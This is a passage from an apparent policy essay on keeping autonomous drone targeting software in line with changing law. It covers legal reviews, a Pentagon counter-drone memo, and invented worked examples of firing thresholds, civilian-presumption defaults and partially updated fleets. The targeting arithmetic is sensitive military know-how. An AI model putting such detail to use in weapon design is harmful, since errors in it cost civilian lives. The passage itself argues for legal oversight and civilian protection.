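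The instruction's preferred release route is the one in the Department of Defense's *Operation of the Software Acquisition Pathway* (2020). It also requires contracts to give the government enough rights in the software to modify it later. Without those rights, a government would have to ask the manufacturer to change even a single number. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, question whether procedures like these can keep up with AI, because its data and models keep changing after purchase.

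The instruction calls for a way to return to an earlier version when an update fails. Reverting is sensible for most faults but risky after a government has tightened a rule, because the earlier version may contain a threshold that is no longer allowed. Engineers should keep the rules in a separate file so they can restore the old navigation software without restoring the old rule.

Monitoring, too, can miss an outdated rule, because a drone that applies one perfectly will still meet its accuracy benchmarks. The software instruction is binding, so it may fill some of the gaps in monitoring that GAO found, but monitors would also have to check which version of the rule each drone carries.

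An expiry date would be a simple way to withdraw an old rule. After that date, a drone still using the rule would need an operator's approval before every attack, and would hold fire if it had no radio link. An interceptor that defends a base needs a different fallback, because people there could die if it held fire.

Some rules are in operating procedures rather than software. Tan describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly find and track targets by themselves. In a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that an operator must still make the final decision to attack. If only the operating procedure imposes that limit, a commander could tighten or remove it within the hour by issuing an order. Removing it would turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one with no new code for testers to examine.

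### When a weapon needs a new legal review

When a party to Additional Protocol I studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, Article 36 requires it to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Each party chooses its own procedure and doesn't have to publish the result. The United States is not a party, but the Pentagon has reviewed new weapons under its own policy since the 1970s.

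American reviewers mainly ask whether the weapon would cause superfluous injury, whether it is inherently indiscriminate and whether a specific rule bans it. These questions are usually enough for a rifle, because the soldier who fires it applies the targeting rules. A drone that selects its own targets replaces part of the soldier's work. In *A Functional Approach to the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the Australian lawyer Damian Copeland argues that reviewers should therefore check the functions a weapon takes over from people against the rules those people would have had to follow. On this view, reviewers of a launcher-hunting drone would have to examine its threshold and its default for doubtful objects.

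The ICRC's 2006 guide to weapons reviews also covers weapons that a state modifies after they have passed a review. It includes weapons whose legality may be affected by a treaty the state has since joined, so a change in the law can require a review even if the weapon stays the same. If the guide is read literally, every software patch would need a legal review. The table shows a more workable division for the launcher drone. It is a suggestion and not settled law.

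| Change | New legal review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Better encryption for the radio | No | The drone attacks the same things |
| Higher threshold | Short check | It attacks fewer things, but may behave differently while it waits |
| Lower threshold | Yes | It attacks vehicles that the first reviewers expected it to spare |
| Same threshold, retrained recognition software | Yes | A score of 0.95 may now cover different vehicles |
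| Move from a desert to a city | Yes | The first review assumed few civilians |

Retraining is easy to overlook because none of the written rules change. If engineers retrain the software at a base, they produce a fixed new version that testers and lawyers can examine. A drone that learns in flight has no fixed version to examine, so lawyers could at most approve limits on what it may learn, such as a permanent list of target types, and only if testers showed that learning could not change them. Directive 3000.09 already requires new testing when machine learning changes how a weapon operates.

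### The counter-drone memo

Hegseth's memo sets deadlines for these checks on counter-drone equipment. According to the Pentagon's announcement, printed in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should generally take no more than 10 days once the reviewers have the necessary information. The armed services may not repeat the safety review of a system that is set up and used as before unless a material change has created a new danger. If an approving office doesn't act on a request within 30 days, the requester must notify the defence secretary's office.

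There are good reasons to hurry. Drones have been flying over American bases, and jammers can't protect those bases while they sit in a warehouse. Repeating a safety test on an identical gun because another service bought it wastes months. The 10 days also start only when the lawyers have the information they need, so they can insist on getting missing test results first.

New recognition software can be a material change even if the gun's barrel, ammunition and mount stay the same. If the software mistakes more light aircraft for drones, the change is as material as a bigger shell, but a busy official might miss it because the hardware is the same. These checks matter more because a supervised gun that defends a staffed base doesn't need the senior review under Directive 3000.09.

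The memo also makes refusal harder than approval. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth, in a corrected copy dated 5 November, told officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". Delay is a real risk and recording it is reasonable, but a matching record of approvals that went wrong would give officials an equally strong reason to be careful. The memo does not authorise anyone to break the law, and it lets officials grant conditional approvals or temporary ones, which require somebody to look at the system again.

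### A changed doubt rule, worked through

Suppose a government adopts a presumption that vehicles are civilian, and its drones still carry software written for the older rule. All the numbers here are invented. The old version starts from the share of local vehicles that are military, adjusts it for what the sensors show, and fires if the result is at least 0.90. The new version makes two changes:

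- **Default:** it starts from the local share or from 10 percent, whichever is lower.
- **Threshold:** it fires only at 0.95 or above.

As before, *L* measures how strongly the sensor data suggest a military vehicle, and a value of 1 means no evidence either way.

| Vehicle | Local share military | *L* | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred lorry on a supply road | 95% | 1 | 0.95, fire | 0.10, hold |
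| Lorry on a mixed road | 50% | 12 | 0.92, fire | 0.57, hold |
| Likely launcher in a town | 10% | 100 | 0.92, fire | 0.92, hold |
| Clear launcher on a military track | 80% | 400 | Above 0.99, fire | 0.98, fire |
| Likely launcher in a quiet suburb | 2% | 200 | 0.80, hold | 0.80, hold |

Three of the five decisions change. The new default is enough to stop the attacks on both lorries. The likely launcher in the town already started at 10 percent, so only the higher threshold stops the attack on it.

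A programmer in a hurry might overlook the words "whichever is lower" and start every vehicle at a 10 percent chance of being military, which sounds like the same presumption. In the suburb, where only 2 percent of vehicles are military, this would raise the last result from 0.80 to 0.96. The drone would fire, and an update meant to protect civilians would kill some whom the old version would have spared.

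The new rule also has a military drawback. If the old estimates are right, about 92 of every 100 vehicles like the lorry on the mixed road are military and 8 are civilian, and the new version lets all 100 go. A government may well accept this because the presumption protects each person individually, but its commanders should know about it before the update arrives.

Testers can leave the warhead and the engine alone. They do need to check these things again:

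- **Evidence:** wherever at least 10 percent of vehicles are military, the drone now needs an *L* of 171 to fire. Even if the sensors recognise every launcher, they may then mistake at most one civilian vehicle in 171 for one. Showing this with 95 percent confidence takes about 500 civilian vehicles without a single mistake.
- **Waiting:** a drone that holds fire more often will stay in the air longer. It must still turn back before its fuel or its authorised time runs out.
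- **Operators:** if the drone asks for help when in doubt, an officer who used to get three questions an hour may now get twenty.
- **Older prohibitions:** an edit to one rule can break another, so the drone should fly again through simulated hospitals and cemeteries.

### When half the fleet keeps the old version

Now suppose the force has 40 drones and has updated 20 of them. A milk lorry on the mixed road passes under three drones, and any drone with the old version would attack it. The lorry survives only if all three have the new version:

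$$\frac{20}{40} \times \frac{19}{39} \times \frac{18}{38} \approx 0.12$$

Updating half the fleet therefore saves this driver in only about 12 percent of cases. Until the rest are updated, the commander could ground them, send them where there are no civilians, or require an operator to approve each of their attacks. The last option needs only an order and a working radio link.

Drones that share data can also pass on the old rule. A drone that has not been updated might label the blurred lorry on the supply road as military with a score of 0.95 and send the label to an updated drone. If the updated drone accepts the label, it will attack a lorry that it would have spared on its own evidence. The drones should exchange images or values of *L* and let each receiver apply its own default.

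An ally may keep the old version on purpose, because its own manual contains no such presumption. The two forces can still fly together, but the first government may supply data for attacks that its own rules forbid. That government could refuse to share data for those attacks, or the allies could agree to use the stricter rule where they operate together. Under the stricter rule, the ally would give up some targets and might reasonably ask for something in return.

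### Scheduled review, triggered review or continuous learning

A scheduled review is hard to forget. It also catches slow changes that never cause an incident, such as new models of civilian lorry that look more and more like launchers. But if the law changes at a random time, reviewers who meet once a year will learn of it six months later on average. Scheduled meetings can also lapse. The Pentagon's working council on responsible AI, for example, stopped meeting for months. When meetings do take place, members may simply approve last year's text.

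A review triggered by an event, such as a new manual, a treaty withdrawal or a bad strike, can begin the next day. When such a review fails, it is usually because nobody recognised the trigger. Suppose engineers lower a weapon's threshold from 0.95 to 0.85 in ten updates of 0.01 each. No single update looks large enough to need a review, but together they mean the weapon may be wrong 15 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. Reviewers can prevent this by comparing each update with the last version that lawyers examined in full, rather than with the previous version.

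Continuous learning is the fastest way to change a system in service. If the enemy starts disguising launchers as milk lorries on Monday, a learning drone might adapt by Wednesday, sooner than any committee could revise its rules. But the drone's software would then differ from the version testers approved. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, said in the Associated Press's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) that people must be confident AI will deliver violence only where they intend. It is hard to have that confidence in software that has changed since it was tested.

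A drone that learns from its own attacks could also learn from its mistakes as if they were correct decisions. If it destroys 92 military and 8 civilian lorries and nobody inspects the wrecks, it may record 100 correct decisions. The next version would then learn from eight civilian lorries labelled as military. Forty drones that learn separately would also soon be running forty different versions of the software.

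Triggers work best for changes in the law, with a yearly review to find any changes that people missed. Learning is useful for recognising new vehicles, provided engineers do it on the ground and release the result as a tested version. The default and the threshold are decisions about acceptable risk, so the learning software should not be able to change them.

### Rules that may only tighten

A force could let its drones or local commanders tighten a rule during a mission but require a higher authority to loosen it. Arkin's adaptor worked this way. This allows fast changes in the less dangerous direction, since a drone that wrongly holds fire can usually look again, whereas a strike cannot be undone.

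The weapon typically fails by gradually becoming useless. Suppose each suspected mistake halves the share of errors a drone may make. After five suspected mistakes, its threshold has risen from 0.95 to above 0.998, and it may ignore nearly every real launcher. An enemy could cause this by making false reports of civilian deaths. Commanders might then switch the drone off and use artillery, which could kill more civilians than the drone would have.

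Letting local commanders loosen rules as well would allow them to correct such mistakes. The case for this is strongest in defence. If a base's interceptor keeps rejecting attack drones as birds, soldiers may die while headquarters considers a request to lower the threshold. But the people under fire are also the most likely to lower it too far, and a setting chosen during an attack can still be in place a year later, when the base is quiet and the interceptor could fire on a passing civilian helicopter.

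A time limit would reduce this danger. The base commander could lower the threshold for 24 hours, within a range that testers and lawyers had approved in advance, and the old value would return automatically unless a higher authority renewed the change. A tighter setting could stay in place until the next review. But tightening the interceptor's setting can also get people killed, so its approved range needs an upper limit on the threshold as well as a lower one.
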